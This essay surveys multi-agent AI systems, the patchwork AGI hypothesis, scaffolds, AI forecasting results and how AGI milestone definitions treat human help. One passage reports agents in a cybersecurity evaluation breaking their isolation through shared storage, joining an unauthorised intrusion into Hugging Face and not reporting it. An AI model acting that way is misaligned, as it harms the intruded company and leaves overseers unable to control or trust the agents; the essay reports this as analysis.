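In OpenAI's tests of much smaller groups, four agents finish some benchmarks in half the time of one, at twice the total cost. Sixteen agents follow a similar pattern, with somewhat lower efficiency. Brown calls the speed-up slightly less than linear, but a linear speed-up would have made four agents four times as fast. He expects the benefit to vary by task. Web search divides very well among agents and mathematics fairly well, but 10,000 agents would probably not write a better novel than one.

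Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, draws a similar distinction from the experiments so far. He finds that adding agents solves many problems faster, but improves the ability to solve harder problems much less, and that this improvement may stop. A million copies of a model would therefore mostly act like a faster version of that model. This is probably right for problems that the model could not solve in any amount of time. But if one agent would need a century to solve a problem, a faster group could produce an answer that people would otherwise not get in practice.

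The agents also organised much of their own work. In the usual design, a coordinating agent splits up a task and gives the parts to other agents, which cannot talk to each other. An agent that doesn't understand its part must stop and ask the coordinator or guess. 林 quotes Brown as saying that OpenAI instead gives agents a few basic tools, chiefly the ability to send a message into another agent's context. The agents then formed hierarchies that nobody had prescribed, including something like middle managers. OpenAI had trained them together and given them some guidance on sensible communication, and they had also learned about organisations from human writing.

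Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design groups of agents carefully, as if building a company, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) now considers that a mistake. If that expectation was wrong, the human coordinator's advantage in the economic model may not last long. It isn't gone yet on every measure, though. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, training often leaves agents working separately instead of dividing the labour.

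### Patchwork AGI

A group of copies is a poor test of whether narrow systems can combine into a general one, because each copy is already broad. The patchwork hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* is closer to that idea. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability may first appear in a network of different agents, none of which is general by itself.

Their argument is mainly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also write scaffolds for particular kinds of work, and a scaffold that helps in one field may hurt in others. Both tendencies produce specialists. To combine them, a network needs:

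- discovery, so that an agent can find out which others have the skill or tool it lacks;
- routing, so that each task goes to a suitable agent;
- shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, so that agents from different developers can exchange work;
- low transaction costs, so that handing over a task is worth the trouble.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Suppose a general agent does a job for $1 and a specialist does it for 40 cents. Delegating saves money only if finding, briefing and checking the specialist costs less than 60 cents. If both prices fall tenfold, that margin shrinks to 6 cents. *From AGI to ASI* cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling 5-fold to 13-fold a year. Cheaper models therefore make specialists less attractive unless the cost of delegating falls just as fast, and any part of that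 cost that requires a person's time will not. Tomašev and colleagues accept that frontier models may become much cheaper and reply that specialists could still cost slightly less, but a slight saving would not pay for much checking.

The hypothesis would be wrong if one agent became general before any network of lesser agents did. This looks more likely now than when the paper appeared in December 2025, because the leading models can now do most of the separate jobs themselves. The hypothesis would also be weakened if networks never routinely solved tasks beyond their best member, or if their advantage disappeared once that member had the same computing budget as the network. Kim and colleagues' planning results count against the hypothesis and their financial results support it, but neither is conclusive because the groups did not consist of the different specialists that the hypothesis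 is about.

If a patchwork emerged, people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues think it could develop gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of work.

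*From AGI to ASI* considers a later stage, in which already general agents form groups more capable than any large human organisation. Some might resemble automated companies, and others might trade in markets. Fast communication could let such a company remove most of its hierarchy, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. This may be a plausible route to superintelligence, but it depends on general agents, which a patchwork is supposed to make unnecessary.

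### Responsibility within a team

A group of agents may get more done than one agent but be less safe. People in groups often do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team might do the same, checking less or passing problems on because another agent could handle them.

Letting the agents talk more might not help, since a group chat can leave it unclear who should act. A team could instead name one agent as safety lead, or have the coordinating agent write down what the others must check. Kim and colleagues found that errors spread much less when a central agent was responsible for checking, which gives this approach some indirect support.

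A safety lead is of little use if the agents' shared objective is the problem. Imas and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were meant to be isolated from each other, found a shared storage area and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of them reported it. In 林's translation, Brown says this was unsurprising, because reporting would have got in the way of the reward they were pursuing. He blames the model's misalignment, not the use of many agents. OpenAI had also trained its agents to be highly cooperative with each other. In the economic model better coordination raises output, but here it helped the agents pursue a bad objective more effectively.

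Agents that work for different people could have the opposite problem: each may serve its own user at the expense of the rest. Suppose ten users share a resource, and taking one more unit is worth $5 to whoever takes it but costs the group $10, or $1 each. An agent that serves one user will take the unit, because its user gains $4. If all ten agents take a unit, each user gains $5 but loses $10. A single agent that counted everyone's costs would not take the extra units.

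That is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, which relies on agents with different owners trading with each other. Using one agent for everybody avoids the waste, but people would have to trust it to treat them fairly, and a network with a single agent in charge is no longer much of a market. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the market and set its rules so that agents bear the costs they impose on others. In the example, a charge of $10 a unit would be enough to stop all ten agents, but someone would have to know that $10 was the right figure.

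## How long the human or engineered part stays useful

The patchwork hypothesis is a recent version of an older idea. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that many limited AI systems could together do any task at a superhuman level, while people kept making the important decisions. The independent writer Gwern argues instead that AI systems that choose their own actions will outcompete those that wait for a person to decide. If Gwern is right, the human part of a combined system will be useful only for a time.

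### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service does one bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. A service may need very broad knowledge, because a good translator of engineering texts has to know some engineering, but it doesn't need long-term goals. Some services develop new ones by interpreting a customer's request, building a system and testing it, so the collection can grow to cover any task. Drexler treats "comprehensive" as effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

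Since the collection could do whatever a general agent could, he sees no compelling practical reason to build one. Engineers can also test services separately and use some to criticise others. He still expects someone to build general agents unless people actively prevent it.

Drexler expects AI to take over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, where speed is critical. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how this might work: competing models propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out the parts, and the plans are revised in light of the results.

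Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replies that many tasks don't divide so neatly. While writing his review, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, so it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that systems trained on a whole task often beat systems whose parts people designed, and that merging services is more efficient when many of them need the same abilities. Drexler accepts that training on whole tasks is powerful, but thinks it works best for building individual services.

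Language models have since provided evidence for Ngo's view on merging. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that each task would get its own model. Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, agrees that the technology developed differently from anything he had anticipated, but thinks his abstract model still fits well. He has a point, since one model can do a bounded task in each of several programs, such as translating in one and writing code in another. But if any bounded use of a general model counts as a service, the theory no longer predicts that narrow parts will be enough.

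### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern distinguishes tools, which give people information to act on, from agents, which act for themselves. One economic argument for agents starts from Amdahl's law. Once a person causes most of the remaining delay, removing them may be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in other ways. Customers also tend to want the result itself; for example, someone who asks for directions usually wants to be at the destination.

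Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to examine, how long to think and which data to learn from. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Locating that threshold to within a degree takes roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but about ten if the system always tests halfway between the highest temperature known to be safe and the lowest known to cause failure.

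Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which takes data and may involve harmful mistakes. Not everyone wants software that acts unprompted, and spreadsheets still do only what their users tell them to. Language models also acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text that they didn't choose. This is consistent with Gwern's view that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

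The market has mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern argued it would. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes the laboratories' work on agents to user demand and commercial incentives. Gwern's chess evidence is less secure. Gwern writes that human mistakes increasingly decided games between human-engine teams from around 2007. In 2014, however, such teams still seemed to have a small lead over engines alone.

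### How a model absorbs its scaffold

A scaffold can become unnecessary in much the same way as a human partner. Suppose a model often submits code without testing it.

1. Engineers write a scaffold that makes the model run tests before submitting and try again if they fail.
2. They run the model in this scaffold on thousands of tasks and keep the runs that a verifier accepts.
3. They train the next model on those runs but leave out the scaffold's reminders, so that it learns to test its code unprompted.
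4. They remove the reminders and write a scaffold for the next weakness.

The verifier matters twice, because a wrong answer that it accepts becomes a lesson for the next model.

Results from a recent mathematics test look like absorption. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems, 24 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous round, ProofCouncil solved seven for $3,200 and the OpenAI model alone solved five for $117. Astra alone thus matched ProofCouncil's earlier score at about a ninetieth of the cost.

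The two rounds used different problems, and the results don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on runs from any scaffold. The harness kept its two-problem lead by using the better model. So a model can catch up with the earlier round's scaffold while the current round's is still useful, though each of the two extra solutions cost over $900.

The training step is better documented in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes how the company Mantic used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, to train the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to forecast. The model's score on past questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Combining models was still useful after this training, as Mantic's best combination used the trained model alongside three others whose mistakes differed.

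Successful runs are harder to identify in forecasting than in mathematics, because a bad forecast can score well by luck. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and the correct forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. The overconfident forecast is worse on average, at 0.33 against 0.24, but it scores better six times in ten. Training only on the runs that scored best on each question would teach overconfidence.

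Some parts of a scaffold are also hard for a model to absorb. Search, for example, can find news of events that happened after the model was trained, which it could not have learned in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

### Forecasters and bots

In forecasting, too, the human contribution can quickly become uncertain. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. That was a large gain for the people, but it doesn't show whether they added anything to the best AI.

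The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the latest season, a gap between the two teams that could easily be due to chance.

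Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots did well as a team because combining their forecasts cancelled some of their errors, but adding weak members didn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The professionals may have used language models too. If they did, the bots matched human-AI teams, which is a stronger result than matching unaided people. To find out what the professionals added, Metaculus would have to compare the same bots with and without their help.

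ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model in 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

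Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The institute extrapolates from those predictions and accepts that this becomes less reliable over time. Questions taken from prediction markets pose another problem, because forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price and none had demonstrably beaten it. A forecaster who copied the price would do well, so equal scores on these questions are weak evidence of equal judgment.

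The Metaculus results avoid both problems because the professionals made new forecasts that the bots couldn't see. Together with the ForecastBench results, they make it likely that AI roughly matches expert human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters, though he works with an AI forecasting company. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, have been tested less.

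In autumn 2025, scaffolds were still worth roughly six to twelve months of model progress in these tournaments. The five best bots with scaffolds beat a simpler version by 5 to 11 points a question, while models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Spring 2026 was the first season in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

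### Four fields compared

The table gives the earliest date with reasonable evidence for each stage. A machine counts as equal to a human-machine team when adding a person no longer improves the result.

| Field | Team beat unaided people | Team beat the machine alone | Machine drew level with the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Unknown, but an engine alone beat the world champion in 1997 | 2005 | 2017 at tournament speeds; unknown for correspondence |
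| Judgmental forecasting | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown; bots roughly matched professionals in spring 2026 |
| Software | Unclear, probably by 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mathematics | 1976, with ordinary software | 2025, on difference bases | Unknown; models found the main ideas of some major proofs in 2026 |

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a program that checked far more cases than people could by hand. In software, trials of AI tools have had conflicting results, and nobody seems to have compared agents with and without a developer on the same whole projects.

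Chess is the only field where we can date both the human-machine team's lead and the end of that lead, and the dates are about twelve years apart. One case is a poor basis for predicting other fields. In mathematics, models took less than two years to go from needing an expert's construction to finding major proofs, although the problems were different. Different tasks within a field can also reach these stages at different times, as correspondence chess shows.

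### Reasons for people to remain

People may stay involved after they stop improving the answers. The simplest reason is that the work is for them. A model may predict which house a family would prefer, but the family still has the final say, whether or not they choose better than the model does.

People also know things they haven't told the model. A shop manager who hears that a supplier is about to close can improve an order that looks sensible from the data. This advantage ends once the manager tells the model, but people keep learning new things, some of which are confidential.

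The law can also require human involvement. Drexler points out that in biomedical research, laws and institutional rules often make human oversight part of the task, so a system that skipped it would not have done the job. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow the move to agents but expects the pressure towards them to continue, and cites signs that this pressure was turning American drone pilots into rubber stamps.

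Comparative advantage is a reason to give people work even when AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do 100 analyses or 10 interviews an hour, and a person can do one of either. For each interview, the AI gives up ten analyses and the person gives up only one, so if AI capacity is scarce, the person should do interviews. But this doesn't guarantee the person a living. If the AI costs $1 an hour to run, its interviews cost 10 cents each, and the person can't charge more than that for the same interview.

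None of these reasons determines who is in charge. A person is necessary for performance if the result gets worse without them, and in charge if they can change the goal or stop the work. Someone an AI system hires to inspect a building may be necessary but have no power to do either. A chief executive who approves an AI's plans may have that power even if they don't improve the plans.

Ngo argues that once a chief executive can't improve on AI's advice or its execution, there is no reason to keep one. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority anyway, because giving it up brings more risk for little benefit. Drexler's argument is strongest when carrying out a plan takes much longer than choosing it. A day's deliberation adds 0.3 per cent to the time needed for a year-long plan, but 14 per cent if agents can carry out the same plan in a week. In that case, a competitor that skips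 the deliberation gains a real advantage.

People could choose faster, but someone who always accepts the first option has little real control. For extraordinary circumstances, Drexler suggests that people could also approve general aims and limits in advance and let the agents adapt within them. This saves time when events move quickly, but people have to foresee which limits will matter.

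## Whether AI milestones count combined systems

Some common definitions of AI milestones allow human help, some rule it out, and some are vague about it. If AI agents did nearly all the work in a company that outperformed every organisation that exists today, but a few people set its aims and approved its plans, whether AI had reached a milestone would depend on the definition. A forecast date for "AGI" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

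### What each definition allows

The definitions differ on whether a person may take part in the performance, whether the parts must form one system, and whether the measure is what the system can do or what effect it has on the world.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects, roughly as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't exclude AI that works with human partners. It also doesn't require AI to be capable in many fields, and Karnofsky deliberately left room for AI whose impact comes from only a few.

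He then gave a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

- it could be capable of doing everything that human scientists do in developing a revolutionary technology, "unaided by humans";
- it could be capable of doing the work behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of all wages, again unaided and at a similar cost;
- a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

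Karnofsky added that AI scientists able to work alone might still work with people, and that the two might be faster together. "Unaided" therefore describes what the AI could do, not how people have to use it.

The research group AI Impacts also uses the word "unaided" in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The definition uses the plural "machines", so a different machine for every task would meet it.

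OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly" seems to allow some human supervision, but the charter doesn't specify how much. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

Metaculus has the strictest rule about combining specialised parts. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the Metaculus question, which require a "single unified software system" that can pass four tests. The tests are a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, the assembly of a complicated model car, high scores on questions from many fields, and at least 90 per cent on interview-level programming problems. The system can't be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one test. As a sign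 of unity, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on the car. In the programming test, a system can't produce many answers and be scored on the best. A scaffold that tests many candidates privately and submits one would probably be allowed, though the wording doesn't settle this.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates performance, generality and autonomy separately. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, a Competent general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Autonomy doesn't affect this rating, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which describes it as a separate dimension of how people and the system interact. A system used only as a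 tool could therefore reach the top level, though presumably on its own performance and not its user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that the framework assesses what a system can do, not how it does it, which suggests that a collection of parts could qualify.

Among the concepts here, only the philosopher Nick Bostrom's collective superintelligence requires many parts. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his 2014 definition, a system of many smaller intellects whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The smaller intellects can be people. Bostrom used "current" to mean the early twenty-first century, so today's institutions don't qualify just because they outperform individuals.

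| Milestone | May people take part? | Must it be one system? | Ability or effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI, short version | Yes | No | Effect |
| Transformative AI, detailed version | Only where AI-centred technology drives the change | No | Ability for science and jobs, effect for other technology |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | No | Ability |
| OpenAI's AGI | A little | No | Ability |
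| Metaculus's general AI | No | Yes | Ability |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, at some cost to the autonomy rating | Apparently not | Ability |
| Collective superintelligence | Yes | No, it needs many intellects | Ability |

No machine is completely unaided, since people build it and tell it what to do, but human workers get instructions too. A reasonable rule would be to count something as help only if a worker in the same job would normally do it themselves. Under this rule, asking AlphaEvolve for a better difference basis is an instruction, but giving it code for the algebraic construction that led to the record is help, because finding a promising construction is part of a mathematician's job.

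### Four cases

Two real examples of combined systems are the team of amateurs and chess engines that won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, and AlphaEvolve working with a mathematician. In one hypothetical case, a single model in a scaffold does every kind of work, including physical work through robots, better and more cheaply than people. In another, a company of specialised agents far outperforms any present organisation across many fields, while a few human managers choose its projects and approve the results. In both hypothetical cases, the system changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

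| Milestone | Chess team, 2005 | AlphaEvolve and a mathematician | One model in a scaffold | Agents with a few managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI, short version | No | Not so far | Yes | Yes |
| Transformative AI, detailed version | No | No | Yes | Depends on how it causes the change |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | No | Yes | Only if the agents could do every task without the managers |
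| OpenAI's AGI | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Metaculus's general AI | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Levels of AGI | No, narrow | No, narrow | Yes | Probably, with a lower autonomy rating |
| Collective superintelligence | No | No | Only if it works as many intellects | Yes |

The chess team and the mathematician's partnership with AlphaEvolve are too narrow to meet most of the milestones, whether or not human help is allowed. The people in them have general abilities, but each combination is superhuman at only one kind of task. The partnership with AlphaEvolve could still meet the short definition of transformative AI if it found something that led to a technology as important as the steam engine.

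The definitions differ most in how they treat the company of agents. Under Karnofsky's detailed version, the company could count as an AI-centred technology that drives the change directly. If it causes the change by inventing another technology, the agents must be able to do all the scientists' work without help for it to count. To qualify as high-level machine intelligence, the agents would also have to be able to work without human help, and the company's results can't show whether they could. Testing this would mean removing the managers from a random selection of projects and comparing the outcomes. Managers who stay only because the law requires it wouldn't count against the agents.

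The company looks like the kind of assembly that Metaculus's unity rule excludes. But if its agents were all copies of one broad model, a single copy might pass the four tests by itself, and the rest of the company would be irrelevant.

### Whether human help should count

A result has the same effect whether AI produced it alone or with human help. A new pathogen, for example, is just as dangerous if a biologist picked it from a model's suggestions as if the model worked alone. Someone who watches only for unaided AI could therefore miss a large change until it was well under way. Karnofsky's related reason for his broad definition was that there may be many paths to transformative AI, not all of which require AI to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

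Measuring effects also has problems. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean for particular advances in AI. If an important discovery needed both a model and a team of scientists, someone also has to decide whether the AI "precipitates" what follows. People have used computers in most major discoveries for decades without crediting the computers.

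The main objection to counting human help is that it makes the milestone too easy, since nearly every research institute is already superhuman compared with one person. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects evidence that groups can do better than individuals. It cites a 2010 study in which groups' performance on puzzles, negotiations and other tasks depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. It adds that this works only for jobs that divide into human-sized pieces, and that no number of people could program an operating system in a minute. An institute that added a modest AI tool would still be superhuman in this limited sense, but the AI would have contributed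 very little.

Counting human help also hides what remains to be automated, which matters for the AI's effects. Suppose an institute has 1,000 researchers, and an AI partner triples each one's output, so the institute does the work of 3,000. If the AI could do the whole job alone, the institute could run as many copies as it could pay for, perhaps 100,000. The partnership and the independent AI might produce identical results on any single project, but the number of researchers would limit how many projects the partnership could take on.

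The argument from effects is right about individual results but doesn't justify treating the two systems as equivalent. Reports would be more informative if they gave both the combination's performance and how much it drops without the person. A developer could then announce a breakthrough by a human-AI team without implying that the AI can repeat it alone.

### Which people to compare with

"Superhuman" also leaves open whether the comparison is with a person alone, a person with ordinary tools or an organisation. In chess, the choice of standard moves the milestone by twenty years. An engine beat the best unaided player in 1997, but engines did not match human-engine teams at tournament speeds until 2017.

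A worker with ordinary tools is an awkward standard because those tools keep changing. The survey's phrase "human workers" doesn't specify what tools the workers have. Allowing a calculator seems fair, and by 2026 a language model is an ordinary tool for many programmers. But if the worker may use the newest model, that model has to beat a person using it. It could do nearly all the work and still fall short because the person catches an occasional mistake.

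*From AGI to ASI* describes an extreme case of this problem, in which people could in theory match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the paper requires a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is judged by the best result it could achieve, even if that means leaving the problem to its best member, so that it doesn't look weak on tasks that can't be divided among people.

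A fixed standard keeps the milestone from getting harder to reach as people get better tools. It also makes the milestone hard to test, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and take away everything invented since 2010. A judge would have to estimate what such a group could do.

*From AGI to ASI* considers an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. At that point complementarity disappears, and this is a higher bar if people can keep improving the results of very capable AI. The paper rejects the definition because its name could be misleading, since people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

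The fair standard depends on the decision. An employer deciding whether AI can replace a worker should compare it with that worker using whatever tools the employer would otherwise buy. A government worried about a system that could overpower a large company should compare it with a large company. To support the claim that AI has reached ordinary human ability, it is enough to compare it with a typical person without AI, which is roughly how *From AGI to ASI* uses the term AGI.

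High-level machine intelligence requires machines to be both better and cheaper than workers, so a system that outperforms every worker but costs more to use wouldn't qualify.

### Collections of experts as general intelligence

Two papers from 2026 argue that collections of specialised parts can be a form of general intelligence or a path to it. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who had argued that real intelligence does "more with less". For example, a physicist can use one inverse square law to understand gravity, electric charge and sound. They argued that a "vast assemblage" of separate calculators would lack such intelligence however many problems it could solve.

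Kilov answers that most human expertise wouldn't meet their standard either. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart problems. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones. People are also bad at noticing analogies. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who split up his army so that small groups could converge on a fortress, then had to find a way to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found it without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone in one experiment succeeded, and 76 per cent in another found at least part of the solution.

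Kilov argues that if we count narrow, brittle expertise as intelligence in people, then to be consistent we must also count it in machines. General intelligence could then be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no unifying principle.

The parallel works well for a single expert but less well for a whole person. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can study it, but a module for reading brain scans can't take up cardiology on its own. Kilov accepts that people learn new fields, usually by accumulating knowledge specific to each one. But that requires an ability to notice missing knowledge and acquire it. A collection of narrow systems that could add new ones by itself would have a much stronger claim to being general than one that relies on engineers to add them.

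Participants in the tumour experiment had already read the right idea, but most failed to use it until somebody pointed it out. A collection that contains the right expert will fail in the same way unless some part of it recognises which expert to ask.

Kilov also concludes from Kasparov's drawn match in León that his dominance rested primarily on pattern recognition and rapid calculation, but the match was too short to show that these were the main reasons for it.

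Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a mathematical case that groups of specialised agents are a better path to AGI than ever larger single models. They assume that real tasks fall into separate families, each much simpler than all of them together. They measure simplicity by dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that matter. With N training examples, the error of a single model falls in proportion to

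N^(−1/D)

where D is the dimension of the whole problem. For specialists, D is replaced by d, the dimension of the hardest family. If D is 10 and d is 2, halving the error takes a single model 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. The specialists need only 2^2, or four, times as much.

Most of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Liao and colleagues assume that the tasks are already perfectly separated and that the router almost never sends one to the wrong specialist. They also assume that the single model has to learn the entire space, including combinations that never occur in practice, but it isn't clear why it would have to. Their formula for how a transformer's error falls with its size uses the dimension of the task, d. If a single model's error also falls with data at a rate set by d, the exponential advantage disappears. The assumption of separate tasks also leaves out anything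 a model learns from one task and uses on another.

Liao and colleagues do consider routing mistakes later. They expect error to be lowest at an intermediate number of agents, because too few can't specialise enough and too many are hard to route between. But the part of their formula that covers the specialists' own error is proportional to the number of agents, so it grows with every agent added unless the addition also makes the hardest task simpler. If it doesn't, the formula gives lower error with fewer agents.

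They also discuss three objections to their position. One is that scaling up single models will be enough, and they reply that scaling works but gives diminishing returns. Another is that their proposal resembles a mixture of experts, a single model that sends each input to some of its internal sub-networks. They answer that agents have separate parameters, can work in many steps and can use outside tools. This comparison is a problem for the Metaculus rule. A mixture of experts is one product with specialised parts, so the number of parts can't be what makes a system "cobbled together". A better test may be whether the parts can use each other's knowledge.

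The third objection is that groups of agents often fail. Liao and colleagues blame badly designed connections between the agents, and consider most current frameworks fixed pipelines rather than true agentic AI. They may be right, but if they treat every failure as a sign of bad design, it is hard to see what result could count against their position.

Their definition of AGI also makes single models look worse. They require "optimal performance" across a nearly endless range of human tasks, a standard no person would meet, and point out that no single model leads on every benchmark. Under the Levels of AGI framework, a model could be Competent without being the best at anything.

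### How a definition moves the date

Four forecasters could correctly predict the same events and still give four different dates for "advanced AI", because each uses a different milestone. Suppose that in 2028 a company of agents with human managers far outperforms any present organisation across many fields. This would count as collective superintelligence. In 2031, a collection of separate machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, with no managers, which meets the definition of high-level machine intelligence. In 2034, one unified system can do the same, and the first unified system to pass all four Metaculus tests appears, which meets Metaculus's definition of general AI. By 2040, the economy has changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, so transformative AI has arrived at some point before then.

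Real forecasts show similar gaps. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is an easier version of the Metaculus question, with tests such as exploring a video game instead of building a model car. In late October 2025, forecasters expected a system to meet the weak version in October 2027 and the full version in June 2033. By early December 2026, the estimate for the full version, in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had moved to April 2030. Thirteen months of news had moved that estimate by about three years, while the two versions' estimates had been more than five years apart in October 2025.

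The same page from October 2025 gave 32.8 months as the expected time from weak general AI to the first superintelligence. Adding that to the October 2027 forecast for weak general AI gives July 2030, almost three years before forecasters expected general AI. Adding medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid, and far fewer people answered the one about superintelligence. Still, someone who read "weakly general AI" and "general AI" as stages on the way to superintelligence would get the forecast order wrong.

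Researchers can also give very different dates for almost the same thing. In the combined forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. Full automation of labour, which requires that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, had the same chance by 2116. The first question is about tasks and the second about occupations, but an occupation is largely a set of tasks, so it is hard to see how the true dates could be 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. Respondents may have considered adoption despite instructions not to, for example, or thinking through particular jobs first may have made automation seem harder.

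The label "high-level machine intelligence" can also cover different requirements. Karnofsky quoted an older definition that required AI to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the label for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, and reports a median forecast of 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the survey's 2047. Leaving out physical work can't explain the whole gap, because the forecasts also came from different people at different times.

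Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their answers put that date 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would arrive by certain years, and their answers put the 50 per cent date 34 years away.

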